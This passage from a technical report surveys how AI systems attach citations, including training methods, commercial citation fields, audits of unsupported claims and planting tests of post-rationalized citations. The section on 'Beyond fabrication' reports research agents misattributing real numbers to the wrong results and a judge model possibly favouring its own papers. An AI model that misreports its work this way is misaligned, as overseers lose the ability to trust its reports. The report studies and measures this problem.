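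In one example, an answer gives the dates when the television series *Bunk'd* was renewed and when the new season premiered. The dates are in the first and third sentences of the first document. Documents and sentences are numbered from zero, so the tag holds two triples, (0, 0, quotation) and (0, 2, quotation).

The training data, ReFInE, started from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected malformed ones. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences fully supported the answer sentence and that the labels were right. ReFInE has about 22,000 triples, most of them quotations, with 7.64 per answer and therefore roughly 2,900 answers. GenProve learns to write links as it generates an answer, but it learns from links that GPT-4o and the experts added to finished answers.

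Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce the reference answers together with their tags. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score combines two rewards, with weights α and β:

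R = α · R<sub>sim</sub> + β · R<sub>prov</sub>

R<sub>sim</sub> rewards wording close to the reference answer. For each generated sentence, a program finds the reference sentence nearest in meaning and computes ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The sentence scores zero if the nearest match is too distant. R<sub>prov</sub> starts from the reference sentences instead, so omissions lower the score. For each one, the program finds the nearest generated sentence and computes the F1 between their sets of triples. Each reward is an average over sentences.

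Suppose the reference lists two triples for a sentence, and the model gives one of them plus another that is not on the list. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. The extra triple counts as wrong even if it points to a sentence that states the same fact. A triple with the right sentence but the wrong relation also counts as wrong. Wei and colleagues describe the reward as penalising citations that do not support the claim, but the formula only measures how well the triples match the reference.

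GenProve was compared with 14 other models, which received instructions and one worked example. The table shows F1 for exact triples, as a percentage, and ratings from 0 to 5 by three human experts on 200 sampled items.

| Model | F1 for triples | Provenance overall | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.83 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.90 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
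| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.23 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 2.63 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.17 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

GenProve came first on both overall measures, although it had the advantage of training on ReFInE. The F1 scores probably understate the quality of some other models' provenance. GPT-5 had a lower F1 than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (20.1), yet the experts rated its provenance at 3.17 and Llama's at 2.40. GPT-5 may often have chosen acceptable triples that were not in the reference.

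GenProve usually cited the right document, with an F1 of 92.4 when Wei and colleagues counted only document numbers, so most of its errors were in the sentence or the relation. Fine-tuning alone reached an F1 of 50.5 on the full triples of document, sentence and relation, and reinforcement learning added little to that. Reinforcement learning mainly raised a language-model judge's overall score for text and provenance, from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. Training on the provenance reward alone raised the F1 for triples to 60.3, but the wording of the answers became very different from the reference.

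Every model in the table did worse on inference than on quotation, and no model other than GenProve scored above 1.26 on inference. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives zero for any relation that appears in the reference but not in the answer. A model that labels an inference as a compression can therefore score zero even if its citation is sound, and TROVE's annotators often disagreed on such labels too. ReFInE also contains few inferences, which probably contributed to the gap. Even so, GenProve would be least dependable on a sentence like the doctor's recommendation.

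### Ablation as a training reward

GenProve needs reference triples to learn from. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, get their training signal from the model itself. Their model reads numbered sentences C, writes a statement r and then lists the sentences E that it cites. The reward for that list is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement probable, and the second is low if the statement is improbable without them. Suppose a model gives "relapses fell by 30 percent" a probability of 0.4 from the cited sentence alone and 0.01 from the rest of the prompt. The reward is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. If a second abstract in the prompt also reports 30 percent, the statement may still have a probability of 0.4 without the cited sentence. The reward is then zero, even though the citation is correct.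 The same happens if the model has memorized the figure.

Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways, one of which is best-of-N sampling. The model proposes ten citation lists for each statement, and a program keeps the list with the highest reward without changing the statement. In one example, a summary of a government report on privacy drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's ordinary citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305, while the selected list contained exactly those three sentences.

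The other use is training, in which the model learned from 2,000 pairs of documents and questions to prefer the selected lists to its original ones. The selected lists tended to be longer, so Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter rejected lists with random nearby sentences to keep the model from learning simply to cite more text. Without the padding, the model did cite more text, and its citation F1 on one dataset was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

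Across five datasets, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. Anthropic's commercial citation feature, which ran on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, scored 81.3. For all of these citations, GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the statement. The results therefore show that rewarding influence also improves support, but they do not measure how often the final citations are faithful.

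Chuang and colleagues also tested ContextCite, an earlier method that estimates influence after the answer is complete. It removes random groups of sentences, records how the probability of the statement changes, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. It scored 64.3 with 32 runs of the language model per estimate and 68.9 with 256.

A system that uses best-of-N sampling measures the effect of removing the cited text, so it could store the probabilities with and without that text alongside the citation. A model that has only been through the training writes its citations without this test, so its links are again declarations, though they are correct more often than before the training.

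### What commercial interfaces return

Developers who use commercial models receive citations as structured fields, which differ between companies and between products.

| Interface | Source identifier | Position given | Source text included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | Document number and title | In the source: characters, pages or blocks | Yes |
| OpenAI, web search | URL and page title | In the answer: start and end | No |
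| OpenAI, file search | File ID and filename | In the answer: insertion point | Not by default |
| OpenAI, developer's own markers | Identifier written by the model | In the source: optional line range | No |
| Google, annotations | Depends on type, such as URL or file | In the answer: start and end, in bytes | Not among the shared fields |

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes the most detailed format. The software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model writes its citations in an internal format. The software then converts each citation into a location and copies the text there. The answer comes back in blocks, each with its own list of citations. In the doctor's answer, the block with the relapse figure would come with a citation quoting the article's sentence word for word, and the block with the recommendation might have no citations.

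Because software copies the quoted text, the model cannot misquote it. Anthropic says the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply. In May 2026 Anthropic called the pointers "guaranteed" to be valid, but in its November documentation it describes the same mechanism without using that word. The model still selects which sentences, if any, to cite. When a developer asks for a list of extracted values, Anthropic advises checking that each one has a citation, because the interface does not guarantee it. Prompts that require only JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none.

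OpenAI's *Web search* defines a citation's start and end positions as its location in the answer. They do not show which part of the web page supports the claim. A developer can also request a list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations because the model cites only some of them. For uploaded documents, OpenAI's *File search* returns the retrieved passages only if the developer asks for them.

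Google's *Annotation* format marks the part of an answer attributed to a source. Positions are given in bytes, and a letter such as "é" takes two bytes in UTF-8, so a program that counts characters can highlight the wrong words. For citations to uploaded files, Google's sample code for *File Search* prints a file name and a source.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's citation fields do not include a confidence score, and neither do the fields shared by all of Google's annotations. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes a minimum score, between 0 and 1, that developers can set for retrieved text. The score measures the text's relevance to the search, so a high-scoring passage could still contradict the claim that cites it.

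These fields also depend on material outside the citation. Anthropic's document number gives the document's position in the original request, so someone who has only the answer can't use it. OpenAI's web citation includes the page's address but not its text, so a reader can't see what the model read if the page changes. A developer who wants a lasting record has to save the documents or the retrieved text along with the answer.

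## How often the cited sources support the claims

Audits of AI systems in public use have found that between 11 and 97.5 percent of claims are unsupported by their sources. The systems differ in quality, but the audits also differ in what they count as a claim, a source and a failure.

### Kinds of citation error

A citation can fail in several ways, and a check that exposes one failure can miss the others.

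| Error | Example in the doctor's answer | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The link for the relapse figure leads to an article that never existed | Open the link and search a web archive |
| Wrong source | The article exists but covers a different drug | Read the article |
| Partial support | The article gives 30 percent only for patients under 50 | Compare the whole claim with the passage |
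| Error in the source | The article gives 30 percent because of a misprint | Compare the article with other evidence |

A dead link does not prove that a source is invented, because the page may have existed when the model read it. A citation can also have the right source name but the wrong link, or the reverse. *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on questions about a urological condition, has a category for links that led to a page other than the named source where the information still appeared.

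Even an accurate source that supports the claim may not suit the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists study design, date, population and institutional authority as things to check before acting on health information. A sound trial in adults, for example, may be a poor guide to treating a child.

### The first audits of answer engines

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. Human judges found that citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star), but the NASA page it cited was about the telescope confirming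 its first exoplanet.

The engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. The correlation was −0.96, but four engines are weak evidence of a general rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied text closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant material.

Scores are much lower when the unit is a whole response, which passes only if its sources support all of it. SourceCheckup, the automated checker in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), can score responses this way. Gemini Pro, used through its API, passed about 7 percent of the time. GPT-4, also used through its API, gave valid web addresses only about 70 percent of the time. A version of GPT-4 with web search did best, but over 20 percent of its responses had no sources, even when the prompt asked for them.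 Doctors reviewed 110 of that version's statements that the checker had marked as unsupported and agreed with it on 105, so false alarms explain little of the version's low score.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test in the opposite direction, from text to source. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This should have been easy, since the Tow Center chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

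The tools often guessed when they could not find the article, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The tools invented some links, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of articles. A copy can still support a claim, so an audit of whether sources support claims would accept some citations that the Tow Center counted as faults. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations.

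### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries with citations that Google places above its search results. Three audits from 2026 found that the cited sources supported 89, 67 and 47 percent of what the Overviews stated.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the highest rate in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April, and 7,583 returned an Overview. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its Overview cited. It classified 11.0 percent of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0 percent of all claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, and disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering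 orbit.

The true rate could be lower because Xu and colleagues did not collect social media pages. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages also changed between the search and the check. But the audit is lenient in other ways. A claim passes if any page in the Overview's list supports it, even if the page cited for that claim does not. The extraction step also missed about 17 percent of the facts in a hand-checked sample.

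Every claim was supported in 41.9 percent of the Overviews. An Overview contains about 13 claims on average. If each claim independently had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, only about 22 percent of Overviews would be fully supported, so the unsupported claims must cluster in some of the answers.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews by Oumi, which builds claim-checking models, at the request of the New York Times. The audit used questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 Overviews, 91 percent gave the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67 percent were supported. Oumi's checker compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the same page did not count.

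The lowest rate is for health. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September. Their classifier, an earlier version of Oumi's checker, rated 47.1 percent of the cited statements as supported. People who checked a sample found support more often, and correcting for the difference raises the estimate to 56.7 percent (confidence interval 45.3 to 68.6). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

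The 47.1 percent figure is 5,735 supported statements out of the 12,175 that had a citation and a clear verdict. Another 4,996 factual statements in the Overviews had no citation. If those count as failures, the rate drops to 33 percent.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of health claims, which is much higher than these figures, but the two studies used different samples and methods. Xu and colleagues' health sample was 74 Overviews for trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words that were written to test medical chatbots. Agnoli and colleagues also tested each statement only against the pages cited for it, and used a different judge. The two results therefore do not show that Google's citations got worse between April and September.

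### Reports by research agents

The simplest test of a citation is whether the cited page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten models and agents that had answered 100 research questions. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of all links were dead, and 3 to 13 percent of all links were apparently invented.

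The two research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for eight models with ordinary web search. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3 percent of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent. The archive is missing many real pages, so some of the links counted as invented may once have worked. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but this error would make them too high.

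Invented links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues let three models use a link checker while answering, dead links fell below 1 percent for each. A separate breakdown in the same paper still lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. The checker could not determine the status of 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a site blocked it or had a paywall.

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested reports from 14 models, including the leading ones of early 2026. GPT-5.4's links almost always worked, and 93.7 percent of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the sentence in only 47.7 percent of cases. Among the commercial models, support ranged from 38.9 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

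Support also fell as the agents did more research. When the limit on tool calls (such as web searches) rose from 2 to 150, support dropped from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but their method may exaggerate the drop. The judge tests one source at a time, which penalises sentences that correctly combine two. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Both rules probably have a larger effect in reports that draw on many sources.

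*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce AI Research, reports the most extreme result. It used a model to compare every statement in an answer with every source the system listed, whether or not the statement cited it. For Perplexity's research agent, 97.5 percent of statements had no support from any listed source, compared with 74.6 percent for You.com's. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the audited systems. The 97.5 percent figure calls for caution because the model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's on 100 hand-checked pairs, and the software failed to read about 15 percent of the pages.

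Some research systems divide the work among several models, so an error can enter before the report is written. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) asks annotators to compare each sentence of a report with the planner's outline, the researchers' notes and a master list of sources. Each set of notes has its own numbering, so "[3]" can refer to a different source in each. If the writing model copies a number without converting it, the report will cite the wrong page for a claim that was sourced correctly in the notes.

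### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Agents that run their own experiments can also misreport the results. *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026) examines papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each paper's integrity before its scientific merit, and only 21 of 135 passed. Its detailed verdicts suggest careless reporting rather than fabrication. Papers did not match their code in 52 percent of the relevant checks, and the judge could not trace reported numbers in 38 percent. It found hard-coded results in only 1 percent. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320.

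Annotators then compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' result files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 matched the result the paper described, 47 were the misplaced values mentioned earlier, and 6 appeared in no file. The sample had a larger share of easily traced numbers than the papers as a whole. After correcting for this, real but misplaced values made up 81 percent of the unsupported numbers.

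One paper reported 1.57 as a "CNOT overhead multiplier", a measure of overhead in quantum computing, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the time one step took. Another paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted one from an earlier paper.

In the labelled samples, simply searching the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. *Beyond fabrication* therefore introduces a checker that also compares the words around the number. It reads only result files and logs written by software, and ignores the agent's notes and code. If C is the set of words around a number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label a matching entry in the files, the entry's score is

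s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

Suppose there are nine words around the number and four in the label, with three in common. Together they contain ten different words, and the score is 3 / (√10 · √9), or about 0.32. The checker requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with ten nearby values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the number only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar entries.

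In one paper, the sentence reporting a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matched an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified the number. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in another agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were correct. But it certifies only about a third of the correct numbers. In the sample set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were traceable. A record that uses such a checker should mark uncertified numbers as unresolved, since calling them false would usually be wrong.

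Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, made the opposite trade-off to the checker. It accepted nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. Among numbers not used to tune the checker, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were correct.

The checker certified 76 percent of the numbers in the four GPT-6 Astra papers it could process, 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers, and between 8 and 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. These figures are minimums because the checker misses many correct numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 had passed most of the judge's integrity checks, yet the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers. *Beyond fabrication* hypothesizes that the judge, which applied only two or three number checks per paper, verified the headline results and missed problems elsewhere.

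All of this evidence comes from one benchmark, and the two annotators were members of the research team. Whatever the exact rates are, the model has fewer chances to attach a number to the wrong experiment if software copies results into the paper directly from labelled result files.

### What has changed since 2023

Comparing the main audits doesn't show whether citation support has changed over time, because they use different questions, units of assessment and judges.

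| Audit | Unit | Tested against | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | Pages cited in it | 51.5% |
| *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* | Whole response | Sources in the response | About 7% for Gemini Pro |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Statement | All listed sources | 2.5% for Perplexity's research agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | All pages cited in the answer | 89.0% |
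| Webb | Claim | Linked passages | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement | Pages cited for it | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and one citation | That page | 39–77% for commercial models |

Models now give valid links more often. GPT-4 without web search gave valid links about 70 percent of the time, while all the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested exceeded 94 percent. This is probably mainly because models now search the web and can copy an address instead of producing it from memory.

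Support for the claims may not have improved. Oumi put the same 158 questions to AI Overviews before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent of all answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* makes the same kind of error as the research agents, attaching real numbers to the wrong quantity. It gives 37 and 56 as percentages of the correct answers, but those percentages would be about 42 and 60.

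Newer agents seem to report their own experiments more accurately. On the 15 tasks in Into the Unknown, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check 6 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never passed, and Opus 5.5 passed 4 times. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and might have favoured its own papers. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30, but OpenAI's agents still had the fewest failures.

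None of these audits measures how often a system accurately cites a source that is wrong. In Oumi's data, the linked passages supported about half of the claims in incorrect answers, but the supported claims could be true ones that appeared alongside a false one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim all the way through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

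In the health audit, Overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not score higher on quality. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the correlation between those scores and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4 percent of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2 percent. Post-rationalization may explain this, but the researchers could not test it because they did not compare answers with and without retrieval.

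## Whether the cited source shaped the claim

A post-rationalized citation can pass every check described so far. To detect one, researchers change the model's input, rerun the model and check whether the claim or the citation changes.

### Three conditions and a planting test

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document supports the claim, causally affected it, and was among the documents the model received. The first two conditions are also in the definition given earlier.

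In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One passage in the prompt states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the first passage looks the same whether the model used the passage or answered from memory. A model that matches words might also incorrectly cite the nightlife passage because it contains "Berlin".

Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They ran only the second test, on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents.

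Command R+ answered 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. It marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually a phrase of about four tokens. The researchers added such a phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, citing two passages. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited three passages, including the one about Nixon.

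| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the original statement | Of these, answers that cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an arbitrary other question | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for a different statement | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

Citing a doctored passage could be faithful if the passage contains enough information to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues tested this by rerunning the cases in which the model had cited a doctored passage, this time with only that passage. The model reproduced the original statement in only 14 to 21 percent of them. It did so more often with the originally cited passages, but still in fewer than half the cases. Most doctored passages therefore lacked the claim, but the model's answers also varied a good deal whenever the prompt changed.

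The 57 percent figure is the share of 476 reruns in which a planted phrase attracted a citation. It does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful when nobody has tampered with the passages. But the paper's abstract describes it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as the share of post-rationalized citations in current RAG systems, "up to 57%".

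### Subtracting what happens without planting

A model might have cited the doctored passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore subtract the rate in a control run, which uses the same passages without the planted phrase:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt contained five passages and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From each sentence with a citation in the model's answer, a program took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage other than the one cited. The model then answered again, and the program found the new sentence closest to the original and checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

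In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

The main results are for phrases planted in a retrieved passage that the original answer had not cited for that sentence.

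| Dataset | Sentences that cited the doctored passage | Attr, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0 | 10.4 to 17.8 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1 | 6.2 to 12.0 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8 | 11.8 to 18.2 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9 | 1.8 to 3.9 |

The control rate is zero here because removing the phrase restores the original prompt, and the model, which ran without randomness, repeats its original answer. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference lowered the rate. When they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate, and models cited that passage without a planted phrase in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

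The control matters most when the answer already cites the doctored passage for another sentence. On NQ, 58 of 69 reruns cited such a passage somewhere in the answer, an apparent post-rationalization rate of 84 percent. Without planting, all 69 did, because the experiment had selected passages that the answer already cited. Subtracting this control rate leaves −15.9 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the control rate fell to zero and planting had an effect of 13.0 points. Wallat and colleagues also tied each citation to its statement, so this correction does not cancel their 55 percent figure.

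The gap between 57 percent for Command R+ and at most 14.8 percent for Qwen may reflect differences between the experiments, so it does not show that Qwen's citations are more faithful. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the doctored passage to the original ones, as it did for Carl Weathers. In Khan and Bhuyan's format, the doctored passage had to replace the original as the citation. Wallat and colleagues also discarded answers that did not repeat the original statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan kept every record. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the words they planted appear in 60 to 74 percent of answers even without planting.

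### Rewarding right answers does not improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Across the four datasets, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 points. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a 3.0-point increase in R-Search's rate on RAGTruth. The reward didn't depend on citations, so it is unsurprising that they didn't improve. SelfCite, by contrast, directly rewards the influence of the cited text.

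The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 7 points in the post-rationalization rate. That is roughly half the original model's rate on NQ and HAGRID and most of its rate on QAMPARI, so an agent could have cut the rate by a third on these datasets without the experiment clearly showing it. The agents had also been trained to run their own searches but were given fixed passages here, so the experiment would have missed any benefit that appears only when an agent chooses its own evidence.

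### What a moved citation proves

The planting tests show that wording alone can lead the model to cite a source. The model cited a speech by Nixon for who acted in *Rocky* after the researchers added two words, though the speech is no evidence of that. It is much less certain whether the original citations were unfaithful.

Suppose the model did take Heath Ledger's name from the article about him, then chose a citation by finding the passage whose words best matched its sentence. The original citation meets all three conditions, because the article was in the prompt, supports the claim and affected it. A phrase planted in an irrelevant document could still change the citation in a second run. The test with irrelevant documents doesn't follow from the definition, because a faithful citation can fail it. The test fits a stricter definition, which also requires that the model cite a source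 because it used that source.

Khan and Bhuyan raise a different objection to their own test. After planting, the doctored passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions when it cites that passage. They did not check by hand how often this was the case. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer.

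A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the source shaped the claim. A model can answer from memory, cite the passage that best matches its answer, and keep citing it because four planted words are a weaker match than a whole article. The 14 percent on NQ therefore measures how easily stray words can attract a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

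*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives some support to the idea that citing and answering are separate. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

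One example asks for the capital of Uganda and supplies the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Copying the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to another could restore or remove the citation, even though the word was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question. The values at the answer word, where one would expect the use of the document to show, had less effect on the citation. Amplifying the components involved also restored over 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether answers were correct. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the processes behind citing and answering may still overlap.

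### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test much closer to the one Wallat and colleagues had left for later. They found a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory.

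The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 percent for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7 percent. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate which of the two a claim came from.

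This is better evidence than a moved citation because it tests whether the claim itself depends on the passages. But it creates a conflict that was not in the original prompt. When the passages and the model's memory agree, both may contribute to the answer, and the edited prompt shows only which one the model follows when they disagree. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share from memory rose with the size of the edit, from 4.6 percent when dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 8.2 percent for 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. A model may reject a passage it would otherwise have followed if the edited date is absurd.

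In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model's answer included both dates and a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20 percent.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim. They conclude that checks of support inherently cannot detect the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, but their experiment doesn't show this. After the edit, no passage contained the original date, so in all 35 answers from memory by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage lacked the date in the claim. Comparing the dates would have flagged all 35, so the classifiers missed a plain mismatch. The conclusion does hold for an ordinary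 answer, where the source and the model's memory agree, because the source supports the claim whether or not the model used it.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest form of ablation is leave-one-out, which removes each passage in turn and restores it before removing the next. Faizan and Alharthi define the influence of a passage r<sub>i</sub> as

Influence(r<sub>i</sub>) = D<sub>KL</sub>( p(· | q, R) ‖ p(· | q, R \ {r<sub>i</sub>}) )

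Here q is the question, R is the full set of passages, and p is the model's probability distribution over outputs. D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, over possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the probability with the passage to the probability without it. Each output is weighted by its probability with the passage. The divergence is zero if removing the passage does not change the distribution.

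Suppose the doctor's prompt contains the registry entry and the journal article, and the model is about to write the relapse figure. With both sources, "30" has a probability of 0.90. Without the article it has 0.50, and without the registry entry 0.88. If all other outputs count as a single alternative, the influence of the article is

0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.50) + 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.50) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives 0.002 for the registry entry. The article clearly shaped the figure, but the remaining 0.50 means the model could often have produced the figure without it.

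Now suppose the retriever also finds a conference abstract that reports the same 30 percent.

| Removed from the prompt | Probability of "30" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | – |
| Article | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| Abstract | 0.90 | 0.002 |
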